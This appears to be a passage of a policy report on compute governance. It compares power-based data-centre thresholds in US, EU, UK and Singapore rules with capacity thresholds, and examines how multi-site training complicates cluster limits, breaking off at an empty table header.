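The treaty drafts base their rules on chips, which officials can count only if owners report them or inspectors go inside. Some laws and bills base theirs on the building instead, and most of these define it by how much electricity it uses, which the grid company usually knows before the machines arrive. One US order defined it by whether someone could develop a leading AI model there.

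### Power thresholds for permits and energy reports

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), an order to speed up construction. It defines a "data center project" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts "of new load dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation." Projects above this threshold may get federal loans, grants or tax incentives, quicker environmental reviews, and sites on federal land.

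The order also lists other ways to qualify for this help, such as a $500 million investment or a designation by one of four cabinet secretaries. These make little difference to data centers, because a data center that needs less than 100 megawatts isn't a "data center project" under the order. They matter mainly for the factories and power plants that supply data centers.

Since crossing the threshold brings benefits, a developer has reason to plan for 105 megawatts instead of 95 and to describe the whole load as AI. If the same threshold triggered safety duties, the developer would have reason to plan for 95, or to describe part of the load as ordinary cloud computing. Counting only "new load" would also miss chip upgrades that use the same electricity supply, however much computing power they added.

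The European Union's threshold is much lower. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report each year on any data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power demand, which is the rated demand of the servers, storage and network equipment, without the cooling. The reports cover energy and water use, waste heat and renewable power.

National governments and the Commission receive the owner, operator, location and installed power of each reporting site, which is most of what an AI regulator would need for a register of large facilities. But the regulation doesn't require operators to report how many AI chips they have. They report computing capacity using a general server benchmark, and may estimate it from the part numbers of the central processors. Operators report each data center on a campus separately, so officials would have to add up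 the figures to get a total for the campus.

The public learns even less, because the Commission publishes only national and EU totals. Its largest size class begins at 10 megawatts, so a 12-megawatt site and a 500-megawatt one look the same in the statistics. The reports are also incomplete, with only around a third of operators having submitted full data, according to Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres*. The Commission has continued with the environmental program regardless, and in July 2026 it published a revised draft of a mandatory sustainability label, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*.

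### A bill to stop construction above 20 megawatts

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to use a power threshold partly for AI safety. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws on subjects including jobs, electricity bills, the climate and federal review of AI products before their release.

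The bill uses both purpose and power to define an AI data center. A site qualifies if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale," a phrase the bill does not define. Regardless of its use, a site also qualifies if its peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or uses liquid cooling. The rack and cooling conditions are meant to exclude ordinary data centers, whose equipment is less densely packed.

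Rack power thresholds suit current AI hardware well. At Nvidia's planned density, a rack of Rubin chips accounts for about 180 kilowatts, nine times the 20-kilowatt threshold. Older chips make evasion easier. An owner could stay below the threshold by putting a single air-cooled server with eight H100s in each rack, though this would take more floor space. The government would then have to prove that the owner was using the site for AI at scale.

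The boundary is broader than the EU's because it includes equipment on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" under common control, so an owner could not avoid the threshold by building two 15-megawatt halls next to each other. Whether a fiber-optic cable makes two distant sites "otherwise connected" is unclear.

The bill treats all sites above the threshold alike. A 25-megawatt facility used to answer customer-service questions and a campus built to train the largest models would both have to stop expanding. The Energy Department could inspect sites and issue subpoenas, but its required quarterly reports would cover water, noise, emissions and wages, not computing capacity or the models in use. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws.

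Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez presented the bill on March 25, 2026. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), dated June 4, kept the 20-megawatt definition. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has since called for a national moratorium, but Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* still described the bill as unlikely to pass.

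### Security duties above a power threshold

Singapore has already tied duties other than energy saving to a megawatt threshold. Its parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7, 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* that a data center that needs at least 3 megawatts for its computing equipment must get a license with energy-efficiency conditions. At 10 megawatts, it needs another license, which requires physical security, cybersecurity, disaster recovery plans, and reports to the regulator on certain incidents. The regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore.

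Britain is close to adopting a similar system. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover data centres with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the owner runs the site solely for its own needs, according to the UK government's factsheet *Data centres*. Operators would have to manage security risks and report serious incidents and near misses to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which could enter and inspect the premises. The bill was due back in the House of Lords on December 7, 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

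Both governments are mainly worried about outages. The British factsheet describes how two data centers serving a hospital trust failed during a heatwave in July 2022, which took down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals. Some of the remedies would also help with AI risks. Better security makes it harder to steal a model's weights, and an inspector allowed into a building for another purpose could in principle also check its chips.

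Laws that can support a safety duty therefore exist, but they put the duty on whoever runs the building. The operator can hire guards, keep a record of tenants and report a break-in. However, a landlord who supplies space, electricity and cooling may not know what a tenant is training and may have no right to check. The tenant could develop a dangerous model without causing any incident that the landlord would have to report. Singapore partly addresses this by also licensing cloud companies, which it selects by revenue.

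A low threshold for all data centers would also cover many that have nothing to do with AI. About two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centers cross its power or revenue thresholds. Such broad coverage makes sense for protecting banks and hospitals from outages, but an AI regulator would have to pick out the few sites it cared about. Britain's higher threshold for in-house sites could miss some of those sites. A company that trained models for its own use on 6,000 H100s in its own building might fall below 10 megawatts and have no duties under the rules.

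### From megawatts to operations per second

To compare a power threshold with the capacity thresholds in earlier sections, one needs the electricity use of each chip. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the other server parts, networking and cooling. A 100-megawatt site can then hold

100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,400 chips,

and their combined dense FP16 speed is

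71,400 × 989.5 TFLOPS ≈ 7.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

At Nvidia's planned 2.5 kilowatts per chip, the same site could hold 40,000 Rubins, supplying 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s. A site at the 100-megawatt threshold would therefore exceed the 2023 executive order's reporting line of 10^20 FLOP/s with Rubins but not with H100s.

The table applies the same conversion to the other thresholds.

| Rule or bill | Threshold | H100s | FP16 speed (FLOP/s) | Rubins | FP16 speed (FLOP/s) |
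|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reports | 0.5 MW | 360 | 3.5 × 10^17 | 200 | 8.0 × 10^17 |
| UK security duties | 1 MW | 710 | 7.1 × 10^17 | 400 | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| Singapore security license | 10 MW | 7,100 | 7.1 × 10^18 | 4,000 | 1.6 × 10^19 |
| US moratorium bill | 20 MW | 14,300 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 8,000 | 3.2 × 10^19 |
| US permitting order | 100 MW | 71,400 | 7.1 × 10^19 | 40,000 | 1.6 × 10^20 |

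A site exactly at the threshold in the EU, Britain or Singapore can hold perhaps 20% to 40% more chips than the table shows, because those three count only the power for computing equipment and not the electricity for cooling.

From the H100 to Rubin, the FP16 capacity of a megawatt rose by a factor of 2.3, and its capacity in FP8 or TPP rose by a factor of five. A facility at Britain's 1-megawatt threshold would therefore have about 11 million TPP with H100s and 56 million with Rubins. The H100 figure is close to the 12 million TPP at which the November 2026 rule on rentals to Chinese companies applies.

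For a rule about the electricity grid this doesn't matter, because a megawatt puts the same load on the grid whichever chip uses it. But a safety regulator would have to keep lowering the power threshold. To cap a site at the FP16 capacity of 100 megawatts of H100s, the regulator would have to set the limit for Rubins at 44 megawatts. To cap it at the FP8 capacity of those H100s, the limit would have to be 20 megawatts.

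Actual sites show the same drift. The research group Epoch AI estimates, in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, that Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power. It projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. A regulator who watched only the electricity would see the site grow by two-thirds while its computing capacity grew 4.5 times. (Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from FP8 speed.)

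Computing power per megawatt also differs between companies at any one time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts. That is about 480 per megawatt, compared with 840 at Google's site in Omaha, so the same limit in megawatts would allow Google about three-quarters more computing power than Huawei. China would have good reason to reject a treaty that set limits in megawatts. Epoch AI also projects that Horinger will have only about 400 H100-equivalents per megawatt in early 2028, so computing power per megawatt isn't expected to rise everywhere.

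### Defining a site by the model it could produce

President Joe Biden's order of January 14, 2025, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), offered federal land for "frontier AI data centers" and defined them without a numerical threshold. A site's main use had to be developing or running AI, and the site had to be "capable of being used to develop, within a reasonable time frame, an AI model" whose performance or training compute would "approximately match or surpass the state of the art."

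A definition like this stays current as the technology changes. Nobody has to choose a number format or revise a threshold when a new chip appears, and a site stops qualifying once leading developers need much more than it can supply.

The drawback of a purpose-based definition is that applying it requires judgment. Suppose leading developers trained their models with 10^27 FLOP. At 40% utilization in FP16, a 100-megawatt site would need more than 13 months to match that with H100s and about six months with Rubins. Someone would have to decide whether either was a "reasonable time frame." The performance test is even harder to apply, because a developer with better algorithms can match the state of the art on a smaller site, and a company's best model may be one it hasn't released.

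Under Biden's order, the Secretaries of Defense and Energy would have made these judgments. Each had to look for at least three suitable sites on land their department managed, invite proposals, and choose winners by June 30, 2025. Applicants had to describe the frontier training they planned to do. The vague wording did little harm here, since companies applied voluntarily and the secretaries could choose another bid. It would be a much weaker basis for a fine, because a company accused of running an unlicensed frontier data center could dispute every phrase of the definition, and a court would have no numerical threshold to apply.

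The order imposed safety duties through the building's lease. The secretaries were to require tenants to follow security standards covering model weights, among other things. The operator also had to sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to help evaluate any model developed, run or stored there. These terms went well beyond the guards and incident reports required by the British and Singaporean rules. But they applied only on federal land, so a company could avoid them by building elsewhere.

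The order lasted six months before Trump's permitting order revoked it and replaced the old definition with the 100-megawatt threshold. The new order also offers federal land but doesn't require anyone to evaluate a model.

A purpose test for safety would also have trouble with the phrase "state of the art." Once leading developers move on, a site that can only train models as good as last year's best is no longer a frontier data center, even though those models are no less dangerous. Under a test tied to the frontier, the capacity needed to qualify rises with the largest training runs, whereas regulators can lower a numerical limit over time.

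### Estimating a data center from outside

A power threshold is the only one that outsiders can roughly check without the owner's help. Epoch AI does this for a public database. It finds sites through company announcements, news reports and satellite images, then looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. In Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers found freshly cleared land and buildings that matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana.

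Cooling equipment is the most informative of the three because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that the massive chillers of a large site are hard to hide. From specifications for hundreds of cooling products, the group worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, size, and number of fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* then calculates

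IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of a site's total power capacity to its capacity for computing equipment alone. When Epoch AI lacks better information, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

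At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The towers' water flow, as listed in a permit, converts to about 212 megawatts.

Permits can help in estimating a data center's power capacity. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often states the number of generators and their power. Companies usually size these generators to carry the site's full load, though the largest AI sites increasingly have fewer. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

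Epoch AI reports moderate errors for its model. In theory, a cooling unit's actual capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. It had used those same figures to adjust the model, so the predictions may be less accurate at a new site. Epoch AI more cautiously estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

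If the threshold is 100 megawatts of IT power, a site estimated at 250 megawatts is almost certainly above it and one estimated at 30 is almost certainly below. For estimates between about 70 and 140 megawatts, a regulator would need to check the site's permit or electricity bill, or visit the site, to be sure.

Mistakes can also be much larger when researchers misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

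Epoch AI's database omits many sites. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026 (range 30% to 79%), and says it is most likely to miss sites under 100 megawatts. Satellite images would therefore be of limited use in enforcing the moratorium bill's 20-megawatt threshold and of almost no use in enforcing Britain's 1-megawatt threshold.

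Getting from power to computing capacity takes a further step:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the server and the network)

Estimating a facility's computing capacity from its power requires knowing which chips it uses, and satellite images don't show the chips inside a building. Unless the company has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from records of which company owned which chips at the time. If researchers mistook a hall of Rubins for a hall of H100s, they would get the electricity right but underestimate the FP8 capacity by a factor of five.

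Building boundaries don't determine which machines belong together, either. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data center if they have the same hardware owner or facility operator, whether or not a network connects them. Its rule of thumb for "nearby" is within 10 kilometers. That convention is sensible for a database, but a rule about clusters would need to take the network into account.

Overhead images also cannot show who is using the chips. Rental contracts between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret, and Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but labels this "speculative." The images cannot show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer questions with an old one. An outside estimate could therefore support a power threshold, but could only suggest which sites meet a purpose test.

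The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which builds on Epoch AI's project, proposes satellite images as one of several methods for verifying future AI agreements. They would be most useful for finding large sites that a government has not declared and for deciding where inspectors should look.

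## Training across several sites

A cluster limit applies to whatever counts as one machine, so anyone enforcing it has to know which data centers are training a model together. Satellite images can show two data centers 700 miles apart, but not whether they are training the same model. When officials wrote the 2022 supercomputer definition, they could assume that one machine stood in one place. Large developers now train single models across several sites, and researchers keep finding ways to do so over slower connections.

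### How machines share a training run

At each step of training, the model processes a batch of examples, and the software works out how to adjust every parameter so that the model does slightly better. This set of adjustments is called a gradient. The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes training across distant sites in this way. Each site holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The sites then combine their gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical.

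No site can start the next step until the combined gradient arrives. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, explains that one slow part leaves all the other chips idle. Each exchange also transfers about as much data as the model itself contains. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way would take about 5,000 years at 60 Mbit/s, a typical home upload speed.

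The sites can also exchange results less often. In DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication), a 2023 method, each site trains its own copy for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Its developers used up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cut the data traffic 500-fold with only a small loss in performance. The loss grows with the number of sites, because the copies drift apart while they train on different data. Going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, according to Epoch AI.

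### Sites that already work together

Google trained its first Gemini model across several sites. Lockwood's notes on training across clusters describe groups of 4,096 chips. Each group held one copy of the model and exchanged gradients with other groups within and between data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as another model that one company trained at many sites. Developers seldom publish the details, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that Google did not make clear how many sites it used for Gemini or how far apart they were.

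Microsoft has been more open about its plans. It connected its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire reports are 700 miles apart, so they can work together on one training job. Its dedicated network has 120,000 miles of fiber. Microsoft says it chose distant sites because of the availability of land and power. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that large training jobs are outgrowing what a single facility can supply. American grid operators take more than 55 months to process a connection request above 200 megawatts, so several smaller sites may be ready sooner than one large one.

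Distance alone can be a misleading guide to whether data centers work as one cluster. In an older analysis of Google's data centers around Omaha, the research firm SemiAnalysis described three sites about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, and expected them to form one gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. Under the 10-kilometer rule of thumb in Epoch AI's database, they would be separate data centers.

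Smaller companies can now rent a cluster that spans two data centers. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports that the cloud company WhiteFiber links two data centers 83 kilometers apart and offers them to customers as one machine. In a test, the link carried 111.2 terabits per second with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, according to StorageReview. Light in fiber takes about 0.83 milliseconds to travel that distance and back, so better equipment could shorten the round trip only slightly.

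### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI studied whether a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States. In its scenario, each site is beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometers of fiber connect the sites. The sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips. At 30% utilization, the chips would perform 5 × 10^28 operations in about 100 days, 100 times as many as the largest training run at the time of the study.

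The result depends on how the time for one exchange compares with the time for one step. Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters and batches of 1.1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which gives 4.8 seconds per step. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. With 16-bit gradients and links of 6 petabits per second, an exchange takes

0.024 s + (72 × 10^12 × 16 bits) ÷ (6 × 10^15 bits/s) ≈ 0.22 s.

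That is less than 5% of a step, so the run would take at most five days longer than at a single site. The links would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

The batch size is the most important assumption. Epoch AI extrapolated it from research on smaller models, and the largest batch used for DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, was only 63 million tokens. With batches that small, each step would take 0.27 seconds, and the run would take about 180 days instead of 100 if the sites could not compute while exchanging gradients. However, the study considers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers would probably spend much of the computing power on reinforcement learning and generating practice data, both of which are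 easier to divide among sites.

Epoch AI doubts that these particular power plants would be available, and it expects companies to prefer single large sites as long as they can get enough power. A network of sites has more points of failure and needs permits from many authorities. The study shows that distance is only a minor technical obstacle, but it does not predict that developers will spread out as far as they can.

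### Training over slower links in 2026

Epoch AI's design needs fiber laid for the purpose. Google has since trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions over much more ordinary links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centers, the new method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for the conventional one.

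Google's models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. The loss is very small, but the model had about a thirtieth as many parameters as Meta's Llama 3.1, and the result may not hold for much larger models. Google also has reasons to use the method that are unrelated to regulation. Training continues when a group of chips fails, and one run can combine older and newer chips. A regulator therefore could not treat low traffic between sites as a sign that a developer was hiding something.

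In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models trained by pooling many contributors' computers over the internet had taken about a thousandth of the computing used for leading models. It considered much larger runs technically feasible, but thought these projects were unlikely to gather enough chips to catch up this decade. Covenant-72B, which *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* calls the largest published run based on DiLoCo, took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the European Union's threshold. The same modelling study extrapolated from experiments like these and found that sites below the proposed reporting thresholds could together support large training runs, at extra cost.

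### Four boundaries, tested on lawful arrangements

A rule can treat machines as one cluster based on whether they share a site, are connected by a fast link, work together or have the same owner. The table shows which lawful arrangements would count as one cluster under each test.

| Arrangement | Same site | Link over 300 Gbit/s | Joint operation | Same chip owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites training one model | No | Very likely | Yes | Yes |
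| WhiteFiber's two linked data centers | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Google's four-region training run | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public supercomputing centers training a shared model | No | Depends on the link | Yes | Often not |
| Two cloud sites that only copy each other's backups over fast fiber | No | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Unrelated tenants in one building | Yes | No | No | No |

A same-site test is the easiest to apply, and how much it misses depends on what owners must do when a site crosses the threshold. The smallest site in Epoch AI's design would hold about 1,530 Nvidia racks with a combined FP16 speed of 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That exceeds the 2023 executive order's reporting threshold of 10^20, so all 23 sites would have to be reported even if each were counted separately. The government would then know where all the hardware was, but not that the sites worked as one machine.

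The same gap would be much more serious under a ban. Suppose a treaty prohibits clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s and counts each site separately. A company with ten linked sites of 9 × 10^19 FLOP/s would comply, yet at 40% utilization it could perform 10^27 operations in about 32 days. One cluster at the limit would need 289 days, so the treaty's other members would lose most of the warning time the limit was supposed to give them.

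A minimum link speed covers connections built for conventional training. WhiteFiber's link is about 370 times faster than the 300 Gbit/s threshold in BIS's 2024 proposal. Google's run, however, used links at least 20 times slower than the executive order's lower threshold of 100 Gbit/s. Google's figure of 198 Gbit/s for conventional training over eight sites is between the two thresholds, so whether such a network counted could depend on which one applied.

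Lowering the speed threshold to 2 Gbit/s would cover Google's run, but an ordinary business internet connection can carry 10 Gbit/s, so it could also meet the threshold. If the rule also counted indirect connections, as the executive order did, most of the world's data centers could count as one cluster.

A joint-operation test comes closest to what regulators care about. The November 2026 rule on rentals uses one to decide which data centers are linked. Such a test would probably cover Google's run regardless of link speed. But a regulator would need schedules, software logs or contracts to show that two sites were working together, and the answer could change from week to week. It is also unclear whether a site that generates practice data is operating jointly with a site that later trains on it. If so, a company that sells training data could become part of its customer's cluster.

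An ownership test would group sites by who owns them instead of how they are networked. It would count Microsoft's two sites together, but also any other sites Microsoft owned that served unrelated customers. The rule must also specify what has to be owned. In the WhiteFiber service, for example, QTS runs the buildings, Zayo supplies the fiber and WhiteFiber offers the computing. If the test applied to the buildings' owner, it would also count all of QTS's other tenants.

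An ownership test also misses cooperation between organizations. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a field-tested system that trains one model at separate supercomputing facilities and accounts for their job queues when assigning work. If different universities owned the facilities, an ownership test would not count them together. A joint-operation test would, but the rule would still have to specify who files the report, as it would for a network of volunteers.

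These weaknesses are a reason to combine tests. A regulator could presume that sites with the same chip owner and a fast link between them form one cluster, unless the owner shows from network records that they work separately. If the link is slower or the owners differ, the regulator would have to prove that the sites operate together. Owners of ordinary cloud sites would have some extra paperwork, but most small businesses would not have to prove anything.

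### Adding up by owner, by customer and by memory

A regulator could add up all the computing capacity a company owns instead of deciding which sites form a cluster. BIS took this approach in the diffusion rule's percentage limits on universal validated end users. A company would have to keep a worldwide inventory and update it whenever it bought or sold a subsidiary. The largest cloud companies would always be above almost any threshold, so a regulator would learn little about a particular training run from their totals.

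Adding up capacity by customer works better for rented machines, and it would catch a developer that splits its orders among several cloud companies. Ansari says regulators could use these companies' billing records today, but the records leave out machines that developers own.

Someone would also have to combine the records of different companies. A public clearinghouse could do this, but it would have to hold commercially sensitive information about who rents how much and from whom. It would also need the ownership checks that Egan and Heim proposed, because two subsidiaries of one developer could otherwise appear unrelated. Requiring reports only on customers above a set fraction of the threshold would keep most small businesses out of the database.

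*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* proposes adding a memory test to the treaty draft's limit of 16 H100s, which would make small clusters less useful for large models. A set of chips would need registration if it exceeded 16 H100s in either computing speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes, at 80 gigabytes per chip). A developer who stayed below the limit would have to either train a smaller model, which uses a large amount of computing less efficiently, or split the model between sites, which requires more communication.

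The study estimates that the memory test would raise the cost of an unreported run of 10^25 operations by roughly 50%. The test would be easy to check, because a chip's data sheet lists its memory next to its speed. According to the study, the burden on others should also be small, since a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory. But this advantage is already shrinking as chips gain memory. The chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks have 192 gigabytes each, so seven of them exceed the memory limit, and a university might have to register a single new server.

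### Tracking chips, money and people

The study also assesses measures that do not depend on where a cluster ends. These ratings are the author's judgments, not results from trials.

| Measure | Effect against companies and other private groups | Effect against governments | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
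| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

A chip registry works especially well against training spread across several sites because such training takes more chips than training at one site, so a developer would have to hide more of them. Checking the chips' locations would help inspectors find the sites, and a large number of chips that stopped reporting would be a warning sign.

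"Low" may understate the burden of a registry. Every owner would have to report sales and disposals, and the government would hold a detailed map of private computing. Many chips already in use cannot prove their location. Counters built into chips to measure how much computing they do would take even longer to become useful. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips had them. If manufacturers started in January 2027, enough chips would have counters sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Until then, a developer could supplement registered chips with older ones, since a single training run can use both.

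Financial records can reveal purchases that a registry misses. A large hidden run would require millions to billions of dollars for chips, plus spending on buildings and staff. Auditors could compare a company's chip purchases with the clusters it has declared. Auditing only companies under suspicion would cost little, but routine audits would expose many firms' business plans to the government. A state running its own secret program could withhold the accounts from foreign investigators.

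Running many sites also takes many people, any of whom might report the project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and they are protected against retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would apply this model to violations of chip export controls. A similar program for unreported training runs could start without new hardware. The government would have to pay staff to sort through mistaken or malicious reports, and it could do little to protect an informant in a foreign state's program.

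Inspectors could follow up on these leads with short-notice visits, like those American and Russian inspectors made to each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. A visit to one site might produce evidence of the others. But training runs that use newer methods can continue after losing a site, so the study recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time. That would require more inspectors and the legal authority to enter several places at once, possibly in different countries.

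## How the approaches compare on counting and checking

The table sets out the main cases, with the per-device limit in the first row for comparison.

| Rule or proposal | What it counts | Boundary | What crossing the line triggers | Who reports | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip limits (2022, 2023) | TPP | One chip | Export license | Exporter | BIS | In force |
| US supercomputer control (2022) | 64-bit or 32-bit speed | 41,600 cubic feet | License for suppliers | Supplier | BIS | In force |
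| Executive order (2023) | Operations per second | One data center | Duty to report | Owner | BIS, from the reports | Revoked |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Operations per second | Networked machines | Customer checks | Cluster operator | State attorney general | Vetoed |
| AI diffusion rule (2025) | Aggregate TPP | Country, or company within a country | No more licenses | Exporters and validated companies | BIS | Never enforced, mostly removed |
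| China sales ratio (January 2026) | Aggregate TPP | One product's sales | No license | Exporter | BIS, with a laboratory testing the chips | In force |
| Draft tiers (March 2026) | Number of chips | One installation | Stricter conditions | Exporter and buyer | BIS, possibly with visits | Withdrawn |
| Rental rule (November 2026) | Aggregate TPP | Capacity that linked data centers supply to Chinese companies | License | Suppliers and operators | BIS | In force, open for comment |
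| Scher and colleagues' treaty draft | H100-equivalents | One site, or linked servers | Registration and monitoring | Governments | International inspectors | Not adopted |
| *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre | FLOP/s | A cluster, or an AI system | License, then a ban | Operators | National regulators at first | Not adopted |
| EU and Singapore power thresholds | Megawatts | One facility | Energy reports, or a security license | Operator | National authorities | EU in force, Singapore passed |

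BIS now applies three aggregate rules to AI hardware. All three concern China, and two also concern other arms-embargoed countries. Each is triggered by a sale or shipment, because BIS's powers come from export law. Since Trump revoked the 2023 order, none of these rules has required American companies to report the clusters they build at home.

### What to add up

A regulator can't add up a cluster's capacity without first scoring each chip in it. Epoch AI's estimates for a Huawei data center in Wuhu, China, show how much the total depends on those scores. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put the site at 97,000 H100-equivalents on November 1, 2026, and at 53,000 five days later. The site's estimated power barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. Epoch AI cut its capacity estimate because it now thinks the site has far fewer of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips than it had assumed, and 83,600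 of Nvidia's weak H20s.

Someone also has to decide which kinds of chip count toward a cluster's capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis of treaty enforcement and say more research is needed on whether such cards could be used to break a treaty. A domestic cluster rule would have to score chips that export officials may never have handled, such as the TPUs that Google designs and mostly uses itself. A cluster limit can therefore supplement the classification of single chips but can't fully replace it.

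Regulators have nearly always based the score on theoretical peak speed. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, put the best speed an H100 reaches in repeated matrix multiplication at more than 25% below its advertised rating. They also noticed that caps in TPP would give Nvidia and AMD a reason to advertise lower speeds, since a higher advertised speed uses up more of a customer's allowance. Measured speed would be more realistic, but it depends on the software and the task, and an owner who wanted a low score could run the test badly.

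Regulators could count the chips a manufacturer has shipped, those an owner has installed, or those a customer rents. There is less public data on installed chips than on shipped ones, and less still on rented ones. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to a company. At the end of March 2026, Epoch AI's database of data centers covered only 5.2 million H100-equivalents at known sites, though the database has since grown.

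Rented capacity is even harder to see from outside. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers only five developers and assembles their totals from power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' estimates. But ownership records can be misleading about who uses the chips. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of data centers that belong to Amazon, SpaceXAI and the cloud company Fluidstack, so counting by owner would assign much of the hardware behind Anthropic's models to other companies.

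Counting shipments is enough for a rule about how much a country may sell. A treaty requires a count of installed chips, because a government that breaks the treaty can use any chips on its territory. The rental rule requires identifying the customers, which can't be done from either of the other counts.

### How many sites exceed 10^20

In September 2024, the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's records was Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, just under the 2023 order's reporting threshold when counted in FP16. By late November 2026, the largest in those records was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,475,000. That is almost 15 times the threshold in FP16 and 29 times in 8-bit formats. The largest center's capacity has doubled about every seven months.

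A count from Epoch AI's estimates for each site shows how quickly others have followed.

| Date | Sites at 10^20 FLOP/s or more, FP16 | Sites at 10^20 FLOP/s or more, 8-bit | Largest site (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
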